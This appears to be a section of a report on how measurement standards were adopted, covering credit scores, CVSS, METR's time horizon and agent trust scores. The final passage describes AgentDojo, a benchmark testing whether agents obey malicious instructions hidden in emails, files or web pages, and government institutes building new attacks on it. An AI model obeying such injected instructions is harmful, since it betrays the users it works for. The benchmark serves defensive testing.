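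It is harder to tell how much companies use these metrics now. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries and found that most respondents' teams used no objective metrics to measure productivity or quality. The sample wasn't random, and some respondents may have overlooked numbers their tools produce automatically. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of metrics for research software, also reports uneven awareness of formal code metrics among developers.

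### Which of the three conditions held

Independent replication doesn't seem to have determined which software metrics companies adopted. Lines of code and McCabe's number were popular before anyone had settled whether they predicted failures in use. Nilson and colleagues found four papers testing each of these metrics, compared with nine for lack of cohesion and seven for coupling between objects. Replication was more useful for correcting claims about faults, such as Fenton and Ohlsson's.

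Open data doesn't explain adoption either. The formulas for successful and failed metrics alike were public, so anyone with the code could calculate them. Fault records were often private. Galinac Grbac and colleagues couldn't get the original study's raw data and had to compare published percentages. Later researchers had more data, so Tahir and colleagues could test 23 systems, while El Emam and colleagues had tested one. The additional data made weaknesses in the metrics easier to find, but it came long after companies had chosen their metrics.

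The evidence for institutional sponsors is stronger, though mixed. The Capability Maturity Model led many American companies to start measuring, but lines of code had been in routine use for about two decades before it appeared. McCabe's number later gained a more specific sponsor when NASA (2022) required safety-critical software components to score 15 or lower, unless a manager or technical authority reviews and justifies the exception. A requirement like this is the highest level of adoption. NASA had commissioned a study of whether to require the metric, so it didn't simply copy other organisations. But the rule came 46 years after McCabe's paper, so it can't explain how the metric became popular.

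Ease of measurement and an early start probably mattered more than any of the three conditions in deciding which metrics survived. The two are hard to separate because the simplest metrics were also among the first, and people may have copied them just because others already used them. The Capability Maturity Model could lead companies to measure more without choosing better metrics, since simple ones could satisfy an assessor. A regulator that required companies to have some trust score for their agents, without saying what the score must predict, might get a similar result.

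## Case history of consumer credit scores

The makers of AURA and VIZI modeled their scores on the consumer credit score, which is attractive because American lenders use it every day without re-examining it. The credit score took almost four decades to reach that position, and for the first three decades there was no general score to adopt.

### One scorecard for each lender

William Fair and Earl Isaac, who specialised in applying mathematics to practical decisions, founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty of the top American consumer lenders offering to help them choose borrowers, and one replied. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) reconstructs what followed, largely from interviews with former staff. Some of the stories are company lore and may be embellished, but the technical details come from people who did the work.

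The lender that replied was American Investment, a finance company. By 1958 it had the first credit scorecards sold commercially, and by 1960 Fair, Isaac had developed a system for all 800 of the lender's operations. A scorecard was a printed card. A clerk asked the applicant questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. If the total was above a cut-off that management had chosen, the applicant got the loan.

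The points came from the lender's own files. Analysts travelled to branch offices and photographed the records of past borrowers page by page. Women working at home turned the handwriting into codes for punch cards, for a few cents a file. For each borrower, the analysts needed the information the lender had at the time of the application and the outcome of the loan. They also had to decide what counted as a bad loan, which some lenders defined as one missed payment and others as three months without a payment.

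An invented example shows how such records become points. A lender has 1,000 old loans. Borrowers repaid 800 and defaulted on 200, so the odds of repayment were 4 to 1. An analyst works out the odds for each possible answer on the form and converts them with a formula:

points = 20 × log₂(odds for this answer / overall odds)

| Answer | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
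| Owns a home | 480 | 60 | 8 | +20 |
| Rents | 320 | 140 | 2.3 | −16 |
| Two years or more in current job | 560 | 100 | 5.6 | +10 |
| Less than two years | 240 | 100 | 2.4 | −15 |
| No late payments on earlier loans | 700 | 100 | 7 | +16 |
| Some late payments | 100 | 100 | 1 | −40 |

If everyone starts with 100 points, a homeowner with a steady job and a history of late payments gets 100 + 20 + 10 − 40 = 90. The same person with no late payments would get 146. Every 20 points doubles the odds, from about 2.8 to 1 at a score of 90 to nearly 20 to 1 at 146. A lender with a cut-off of 100 would refuse the first applicant and accept the second.

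The logarithm lets the clerk add instead of multiply, which mattered in small-town offices without calculators. Addition counts some evidence twice, since homeowners also tend to have steady jobs, but statisticians can correct for this. The weights also have a justification, unlike those in the seven agent trust scores. Late payments subtract 40 points because, in this lender's records, people who had paid late before were much more likely to default.

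Fair, Isaac regarded each scorecard, which cost about $32,000 to develop, as valid only for the lender whose files it was built from. The same applicant could be a good risk at one lender and a poor one at another, so there were many incompatible scores, much as there are for agents now. But the credit scores had users. A lender that bought one could check whether it was making the same number of loans with fewer defaults. The makers of agent trust scores have mostly skipped customer-specific scores and started with a general one.

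### From many scores to one scale

Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders and sell reports on individual borrowers. Around 1980, Fair, Isaac began building scorecards from bureau records alone. One of its analysts tried to design a single scorecard for any bureau's data but found it impossible because the bureaus recorded different things, so the company built a separate one for each bureau. In 1989 it introduced a general-purpose score, now known as the FICO score, and by 1991 it had agreements with all three national bureaus, today's Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

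Other companies had sold scores through the bureaus before Fair, Isaac did, but Fair, Isaac had many satisfied customers, because by then it had built custom scorecards for nearly every important lender in the country. Poon recounts how it persuaded the largest of these lenders to ask the bureaus for its score. When the bureau TRW (now Experian) tried to back out of negotiations, presumably to promote a score of its own, lenders threatened to leave. The bureaus were still unenthusiastic about selling the score, so Fair, Isaac's staff went from city to city with the bureaus' salespeople, teaching lenders how to use it.

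The three versions used different data and formulas, but Fair, Isaac scaled them so that the same number meant the same risk at every bureau. If a raw total of 210 at one bureau and 95 at another both corresponded to repayment odds of 20 to 1, both would become the same published score. Fair, Isaac based this conversion on observed defaults, whereas HOL's method for agents converts score ranges because it has no outcomes to use. The bureaus' files on any one person still differed, so a borrower could have three different scores on the same day.

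Federal law had already given lenders a reason to prefer tested scores. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and Poon, citing the sociologist Donncha Marron, reports that legislators accepted scoring as a way to remove subjective discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the act, separates "judgmental" lending from systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must be developed by comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must be able to show that it was validated with accepted statistical methods and is revalidated periodically. A qualifying system can use an applicant's age as a predictor, provided it doesn't count old age against anyone. Judgmental lenders have much less freedom to use age.

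Regulation B favored scores backed by a certain kind of evidence, but it did not require lenders to use any score. Based on what their makers have disclosed, none of the seven agent trust scores would qualify.

### Freddie Mac asks for scores

Credit card companies and car lenders used credit scores long before mortgage lenders did. Mortgage lenders started using them because of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies the government set up to buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into investments. Most lenders want to be able to sell to these companies, so the companies' standards spread through the market.

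Accounts differ on what Freddie Mac did in July 1995. *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, a trade report from the period in American Banker, says it was "asking lenders" to add bureau scores to their usual review and to examine applicants with poor scores most closely. *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a later study by Bubb and Kaufman, says Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae "required" lenders to adopt score cut-offs. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) dates Freddie Mac's letter to 11 July and reports that the letter set 660 as the threshold for the safest class of loans, though an applicant's other strengths could make up for a lower score.

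A request to consider a score belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder of adoption, and a requirement belongs on the fifth. Freddie Mac's request seems to have become a requirement as Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae built scores into the software that lenders used to assess loans. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, states in *Credit Scores* (2026) that for decades both companies required a score from one model, Classic FICO, whenever a borrower had one.

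Freddie Mac chose a bureau score partly because it was hard to tamper with. Mortgage brokers used to compile applicants' credit reports from several bureaus and could make them look better in the process. Freddie Mac had also tested the score. Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, told American Banker that in the early 1990s the company had compared many features of past applications with how the loans turned out, and had found general credit scores highly predictive. Freddie Mac later reported that borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those with scores over 660.

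A score designed for credit cards and small loans had therefore passed a test on mortgages, run by a buyer that hadn't made the score and would lose money if it was wrong. Nobody outside Freddie Mac could check the result, and the company was defending its own policy when it published the figure of 18. Still, this is closer to independent replication before adoption than anything in the history of software metrics.

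Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold of 660 in October 1995. Industry insiders told Poon that it had no choice, because once Freddie Mac was using scores to reject risky loans, lenders offered the rejects to Fannie Mae. This pressure is stronger than in the earlier model of switching, where a maker that keeps its own metric only misses the benefits of sharing, because holding out left Fannie Mae with worse loans than before. Similarly, if most marketplaces screened agents with a score that predicted fraud, the rejected agents could gather in the marketplace that didn't.

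The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's then helped spread FICO scores to mortgages that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae didn't buy. When it checked other companies' underwriting software, it used FICO scores as one of its benchmarks, which pressured developers to include them. In 1998, about half of ordinary mortgages and 30% of riskier ones had a credit score on file, and by 2003 nearly all did.

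### A closed formula with open results

All this happened without open data or an open formula. Fair, Isaac kept its calculations secret, the bureaus sold their records, and borrowers had no general right to see their own scores until a California law began to change that in 2000. A metric can therefore become trusted infrastructure without being open.

Large lenders could adopt credit scores without knowing how the formula worked because they had their own outcome data. A bank could obtain scores for people it had lent to years earlier, count the defaults at each score level, and see whether low scorers had defaulted more. Small lenders and the public couldn't do this and had to rely on the large lenders' experience. Most people choosing an AI agent today can't test trust scores this way either, and nobody else has done it for them.

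When political criticism of the secrecy around FICO scores grew around 2000, Fannie Mae removed the scores from its own calculation of a loan's risk and used other credit data instead, but it still required lenders to submit the scores. Poon infers that investors needed them to compare Fannie Mae's loans with other loans. If so, the scores were still useful to Fannie Mae because others used them, even though it no longer needed them to predict defaults.

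### What lenders stopped checking

Relying on the score changed how lenders behaved, which made the score less accurate. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home) explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on these loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

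Lenders once also relied on what they learned by talking to borrowers or examining their circumstances, such as whether a job looked secure. Investors who buy loans can't verify such impressions and won't pay extra for them, so as lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to collect this kind of information.

The same score can correspond to a different risk of default when loan officers screen applicants differently, even if the formula and the applicants stay the same. Suppose ten of 100 applicants with a score of 600 would default. A loan officer who phones their employers identifies and refuses six of those ten, so four of the remaining 94 borrowers default, or 4.3%. An officer who makes no calls lends to all 100, and 10% default. A model based on the first officer's records would predict fewer than half of the second officer's defaults.

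Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in the real loans. They fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders sold more loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and large loans relative to their homes' value, and they were also larger for borrowers with little paperwork. A conversation would have helped most in these cases. When they fitted the model to part of the early period and predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was about zero.

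Falling house prices also contributed to the defaults, but about half of the error remained after the researchers accounted for them and kept updating the model with newer loans. A trust score for agents could fail in the same way. Suppose agents with high scores cause few problems in 2026 partly because their users watch them closely. If those users then stop watching because the scores are high, the 2026 record will understate the problems that follow.

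Lenders also treated applicants differently on either side of a cut-off. Bubb and Kaufman found that both the number of loans and the default rate jumped at scores of 620 and 660. A borrower with a score of 620 should be very slightly safer than one with 619, yet borrowers at or just above 620 defaulted more often because lenders had examined their applications less carefully.

Economists disagree about the cause. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig argued that investors were more willing to buy loans with scores of 620 or above, so lenders had less to lose from careless checks. Bubb and Kaufman found no matching jump in the share of loans that lenders sold. They argue that lenders were following Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae guidelines to check low scorers more closely. They also found that the cut-offs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for such loans had shut down. This is good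 evidence against the first explanation, which was based mainly on data that covered only sold loans. It also suggests that large buyers could still make lenders follow their rules, which complicates the view that lending was careless. On either account, lenders let a good enough score replace some of their checking.

Bond ratings show what can happen when governments write a measure into law. In 1936, American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative, and from 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings from approved agencies to set how much capital brokers needed. Investors then had to pay attention to ratings whether or not they believed them. The agencies had decades of default records for company bonds but much less experience with securities made from subprime mortgages. They still gave many of these securities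 their top grade, AAA. The ABX index for AAA subprime securities, which falls as the cost of insuring them against default rises, dropped by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to replace their references to credit ratings with other standards.

### Two decades to challenge FICO

The three credit bureaus launched a rival to FICO, VantageScore, in 2006. It is hard to think of better-placed challengers, since they owned the data, already sold scores to lenders and knew every customer. Yet it took them twenty years to get into the largest part of the mortgage market. FHFA lists the main steps since Congress intervened:

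| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress requires a process for testing newer scores |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO score, FICO 10T, after tests by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| July 2024 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish VantageScores for tens of millions of past loans |
| January 2025 | FHFA postpones the change, which was due at the end of that year, without setting a new date |
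| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders will be able to choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders gets permission to use VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders can use it |

Habit and switching costs explain only part of the delay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had made FICO standard in mortgages, accepted only Classic FICO, so a lender that preferred VantageScore couldn't use it for loans it meant to sell to them.

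The 2024 data release was much more open than anything during FICO's rise. Outsiders could compare the new scores with what had happened to the loans. The release probably helped lenders prepare, but it didn't bring VantageScore into the market by itself, since more than two years passed before all lenders could use the score.

Once the rules changed, use of VantageScore grew quickly. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, reports from the company's own figures that its share of the mortgages turned into securities rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October. The value of these loans rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion while the total market shrank. The starting point is uncertain. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*, gives a share of more than 9% during a trial with 50 lenders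 that began in May, which is hard to reconcile with 5% in September.

Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* gives a higher figure of 37%, but this is the share of ordinary mortgage applications in the company's software in September that included a VantageScore, and an application can include a score that the lender doesn't end up using. The early growth also came from a few large companies. On 14 August, VantageScore accounted for over 30% of the loans that United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket each sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while other lenders lagged (Finkelstein, 2026, *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*).

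Lenders may have had a reason to switch that was unrelated to accuracy. Until October, they had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fees on a loan. Now they use the same fee table for FICO scores and VantageScores, without the subtraction. United Wholesale Mortgage has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Such a borrower would have counted as a 688 under the old rule and now counts as a 708. Lenders can choose which score to use for each loan, so they can pick the one that makes it cheaper.

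This is the ratings shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp described, and it depends on whether a score of 708 means the same risk on both scales. FHFA tested VantageScore 4.0 and found it accurate enough to approve, but that doesn't make its numbers interchangeable with FICO's. If borrowers with a VantageScore of 708 default more often than those with a FICO score of 708, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will undercharge for the risk. Researchers should be able to check this with the published data.

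Price and politics have helped VantageScore too. Bill Pulte, the director of the FHFA, accuses FICO of running a monopoly and claims that it has raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. Although the regulator openly supports VantageScore, a mortgage professional with 44 years in the industry predicted that it would take a long time to become standard (Once, 2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*). The lender Pennymac still requires both scores on VantageScore loans that it buys from other lenders.

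FICO is also likely to remain in the market after its old score is retired. According to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026), FHFA plans to retire Classic FICO in September 2028, when it expects to open FICO 10T to lenders generally. This history is somewhat encouraging for a maker of agent trust scores that gets established first, but a latecomer with a better score might need the sponsor itself to change its mind.

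### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Credit bureaus had been collecting repayment records for decades before anyone turned them into a general score. No comparable organisation has pooled records of AI agents' failures across many companies, and a score might need a very large number of them. When Standard & Poor's checked a mortgage underwriting system, it asked for a random sample of 10,000 to 15,000 loans made over three years, plus 1,000 bad loans. If an agent causes a serious loss once in 10,000 jobs, finding 1,000 losses would take records of ten million jobs.

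Everyone would also have to agree on what counts as a serious loss. Lenders disagreed about how many missed payments made a loan bad, but they were all counting missed payments. An AI agent can leak a customer's data, buy the wrong flight or delete a database, and its record on one kind of failure may be of little use in predicting another.

An agent may change too often to build up a record. Poon notes that Standard & Poor's rechecked approved systems every six months and made their developers promise not to modify them without telling the company. An agent's developer might replace the underlying model several times in three years. The agent keeps its name, but its record then describes a different system. A borrower who loses a job or gets divorced is still the same person. The owner of an agent on ERC-8004 can also sell its good record to a stranger, which a borrower can't do with a credit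 history.

Agents may also fail together. Borrowers do too when house prices fall, which is one reason mortgage models did so badly. But thousands of agents can share one underlying model, so a single new attack could make all their scores wrong on the same day, even those of agents with spotless records.

These problems are smaller for a company that keeps its own records of one kind of work. A marketplace that knows which jobs ended in a refund could use those records to calculate points, much as Fair, Isaac did for American Investment in 1958, and recalculate the points whenever a popular model changed. The score might be useless to anyone else, but the marketplace could check whether it predicted refunds.

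## Case reports of AI and security measures that outsiders adopted

In the early 2000s, security teams had much the same problem that buyers of AI agents have now. Most software vendors and security organisations rated the severity of software flaws with their own proprietary methods. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Mell, Kent and Romanosky, 2006) explains that other organisations had no consistent way to translate one set of ratings into another. A shared score has since replaced many of those methods, and some of its users are required to use it.

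### One severity score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. According to The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world's most popular security vulnerability scoring system*, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American government on protecting essential services, introduced it in 2004. A year later the council asked FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, to look after it.

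The main figure, called the base score, adds how easy a flaw is to exploit to how much damage it can do. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the affected component, the two parts are:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Each is 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low harm and 0.56 for high harm.

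A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a little private data, without a password or a user's help, gets a CVSS score of 5.3. This is the sum of exploitability (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89) and impact (6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41). If the analyst judges the attack hard to carry out, 0.77 becomes 0.44 and the score drops to 3.7 (CVSS always rounds up).

That decision might matter a lot to a merchant. The payment-card industry's security rules require many merchants to hire an approved company to scan their systems at least every three months, and a merchant usually fails the scan if it finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or more. A merchant given the 5.3 would have to fix the flaw and scan again, while one given the 3.7 would pass. These rules put CVSS on the top rung of the ladder of adoption.

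In 2006, Mell and colleagues still thought that CVSS had significant technical and policy obstacles to overcome. By November 2007, its users included the Department of Homeland Security, Cisco, Symantec and the railway company Union Pacific, according to Microsoft's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) Explained* (2007). Some of these users had helped make it. Reid, who worked at Cisco, co-wrote *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007), which explains the reasons for the changes in the second version. Union Pacific is a better example of an outsider.

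Mell and Scarfone worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a free public catalogue of software flaws. By December 2020, it included CVSS base scores for almost all known flaws, so a company could use the scores without learning to calculate them. By contrast, anyone who wants an *AgentAudit* score for an agent has to run the tests themselves.

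Vendors also gave up little by switching to CVSS. Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* presents CVSS as a solution to the problem of multiple, incompatible scoring systems. A vendor's severity ratings helped its customers decide what to fix, but vendors seldom sold the ratings as a product. The maker's benefit from its own metric, *b* in the model of switching, was probably small. It is larger for a company like VIZI, which sells its score.

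CVSS gained a government sponsor, a neutral custodian, an open formula and free scores within a few years, so its history can't show which of these mattered most to its adoption. The sponsor came before wide use, though. Booth, Franklin and colleagues (2014) note that the council commissioned CVSS to support a global framework for disclosing flaws, so it had an intended use from the start.

### An unexplained formula

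The CVSS formula includes the constants 8.22 and 6.42. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, complained that nobody had justified the formula, either formally or with data. It also pointed out that "low" and "high" only express an order, yet CVSS assigns them numbers and does arithmetic with them. The numbers imply, for example, that high harm is about two and a half times as bad as low harm.

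They also complained that organisations use CVSS scores to decide what to fix first. That decision requires an estimate of risk, but the score measures only severity. A flaw that scores 9.8 is urgent on a server that handles payments but may not matter on a disconnected test machine. CVSS has optional adjustments for this, but the National Vulnerability Database leaves them to each organisation. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, written for the system's 20th anniversary, reports that people still misuse the scoring rules and argue about the system.

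FIRST has responded to some of this. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaws. This makes it clearer where the numbers come from, although the experts were still judging severity, not predicting attacks. FIRST also publishes a separate score that uses records of past attacks to estimate the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CVSS was already widely used before FIRST offered a score based on attack records.

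### The version for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most common security weaknesses in software, has a project to extend CVSS to AI. According to Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, the project's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds factors such as an agent's autonomy, the manipulation of its goals and the risks of several agents working together.

AIVSS starts with advantages, since security teams already know CVSS, and OWASP doesn't sell agents. But a web search found no outside users. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a web page, describes version 0.8 as still in community review and without the adoption that CVSS has. The website is unsigned, so this is weak evidence, and a single search could easily miss a security team that uses the score internally.

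OWASP (2025) announced that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft "now reference or embed" its guide to threats against agents and how to reduce them. This doesn't show that either company uses AIVSS, because a company can use a list of threats without scoring any of them. The announcement mentions AIVSS only to say that OWASP's list of the top ten agent risks connects to it.

The release of AIVSS version 0.8 in March 2026 doesn't show whether outsiders have adopted it either. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, calls the release a "landmark collaboration" with AIUC-1, the certificate for agents, and other OWASP projects. These are co-publishers, so their support is no more independent than that of Experian's collaborators.

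### Measuring agents in human working time

The best-known measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete with a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work unattended, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

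In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives people and agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks the results. The people are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 70.

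METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* is higher for abler agents, and *β* is the amount by which each doubling of the task's length lowers the log odds. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and

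50% time horizon = 2^(*α*/*β*)

A hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. Its odds are 2 to 1 on a 64-minute task and 4 to 1 on a 32-minute task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 32 minutes. On a 512-minute task, or about eight and a half hours, its chance of success is 20%.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Whether it succeeded depended largely on the particular task. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. Someone considering GPT-5 for a particular two-hour job would therefore learn more from trying it on that job than from the horizon.

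The time horizon measures how much an agent can do rather than how far it can be trusted, and a longer horizon could make a badly behaved agent more dangerous. But it is a home-grown metric, and outsiders have examined it far more closely than they have examined any of the seven trust scores.

### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results but keeps some tasks private. Anyone can therefore refit the curves, but repeating the whole experiment would require the private tasks and a new group of human experts. Most outside work on the time horizon reanalyzes METR's measurements, which is a weaker check than independent replication.

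The most thorough example is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, then tested their curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

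They found that a task's difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time it takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made a much smaller advance than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. The new estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

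Repeated runs on the same task also provide less information than independent runs would. If a model's runs were independent, they should all have agreed in about 60% of cases, but they all agreed in 83%. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks, and adding runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost match METR's published horizons, and they match them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with somewhat misleading time labels. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

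*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines a different weakness, the measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each task's time as exact, but a typical time rests on about four attempts, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate for lack of a valid measurement. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

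The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, all the horizons would halve but their growth rate would stay the same. A bias that affected long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check.

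METR (2026) found a mistake of its own and described it in a post about how modelling choices affect the results. Correcting the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Other researchers have borrowed the method. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles and finds it useful for ranking models. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its people and problems, rather than as fixed properties of the models. The method doesn't work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR in which the time humans took was a poor guide to AI success on video tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful work.

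### When the tasks are too easy

A time horizon is hard to estimate once agents can do nearly all the tasks, because their estimated success rate then falls to 50% at a task length for which there is little or no data. METR had this problem for most of 2026. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of them had measured human completion times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

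*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much precision METR's time-horizon measurements had lost. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide for anyone to use the result to choose between two leading models. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

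*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, contains METR's current version. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

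Adding tasks such as test design makes the measure more realistic but harder to repeat. Two laboratories should get the same answer when a program checks whether code runs, but readers may disagree about whether a test design is useful.

In its January update, METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built to run its tests, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, but kept its own metric, the time horizon. METR's reputation depends on the time horizon and hardly at all on Vivaria, so both choices are roughly what the model of switching predicts.

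### Does the horizon hold at work?

The day after the November update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart no longer matched how AI performs at work. OpenAI and Google had published horizons for tasks that their own employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the chart implied 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

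Some of this gap comes from the method. METR hadn't measured those long horizons, so Naam used extrapolations based on another index of AI capability, which is risky in a range where METR considered even its own measurements unreliable. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes tasks nobody could complete. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks.

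These problems probably don't account for a factor of 33. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. METR had warned readers to expect this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR had also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. So Naam's objection is stronger against the forecasters than against METR, whose chart shows measurements from a particular set of tasks.

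The measure is also used outside METR. OpenAI and Google adopted METR's unit but used their own tasks. Forecasters rely on METR's published figures for their own research, which counts as independent adoption. Nguyen and Fithian add that the chart helped start campaigns to slow AI down, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. No law or contract is known to require a time horizon.

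Critics began to question the time horizon in 2025, but the chart was already famous by the time Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis appeared in October 2026 and ErnestScribbler's in late November. Replication therefore doesn't explain its popularity. The unit probably helped, because it is easy to picture. "It can do a five-hour job about half the time" needs less explanation than a score of 80, even if people often misunderstand it.

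### A university's test and a consortium's grades

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024 to test whether agents can do ordinary office tasks without following malicious instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages they read. The American government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adapted it for its own tests of agents and worked with its British counterpart on new attacks. They could extend AgentDojo only because they had its code, which is public. The institutes hadn't made AgentDojo and could have built their own test instead, so this is a clear case of independent adoption, on at least the second rung.

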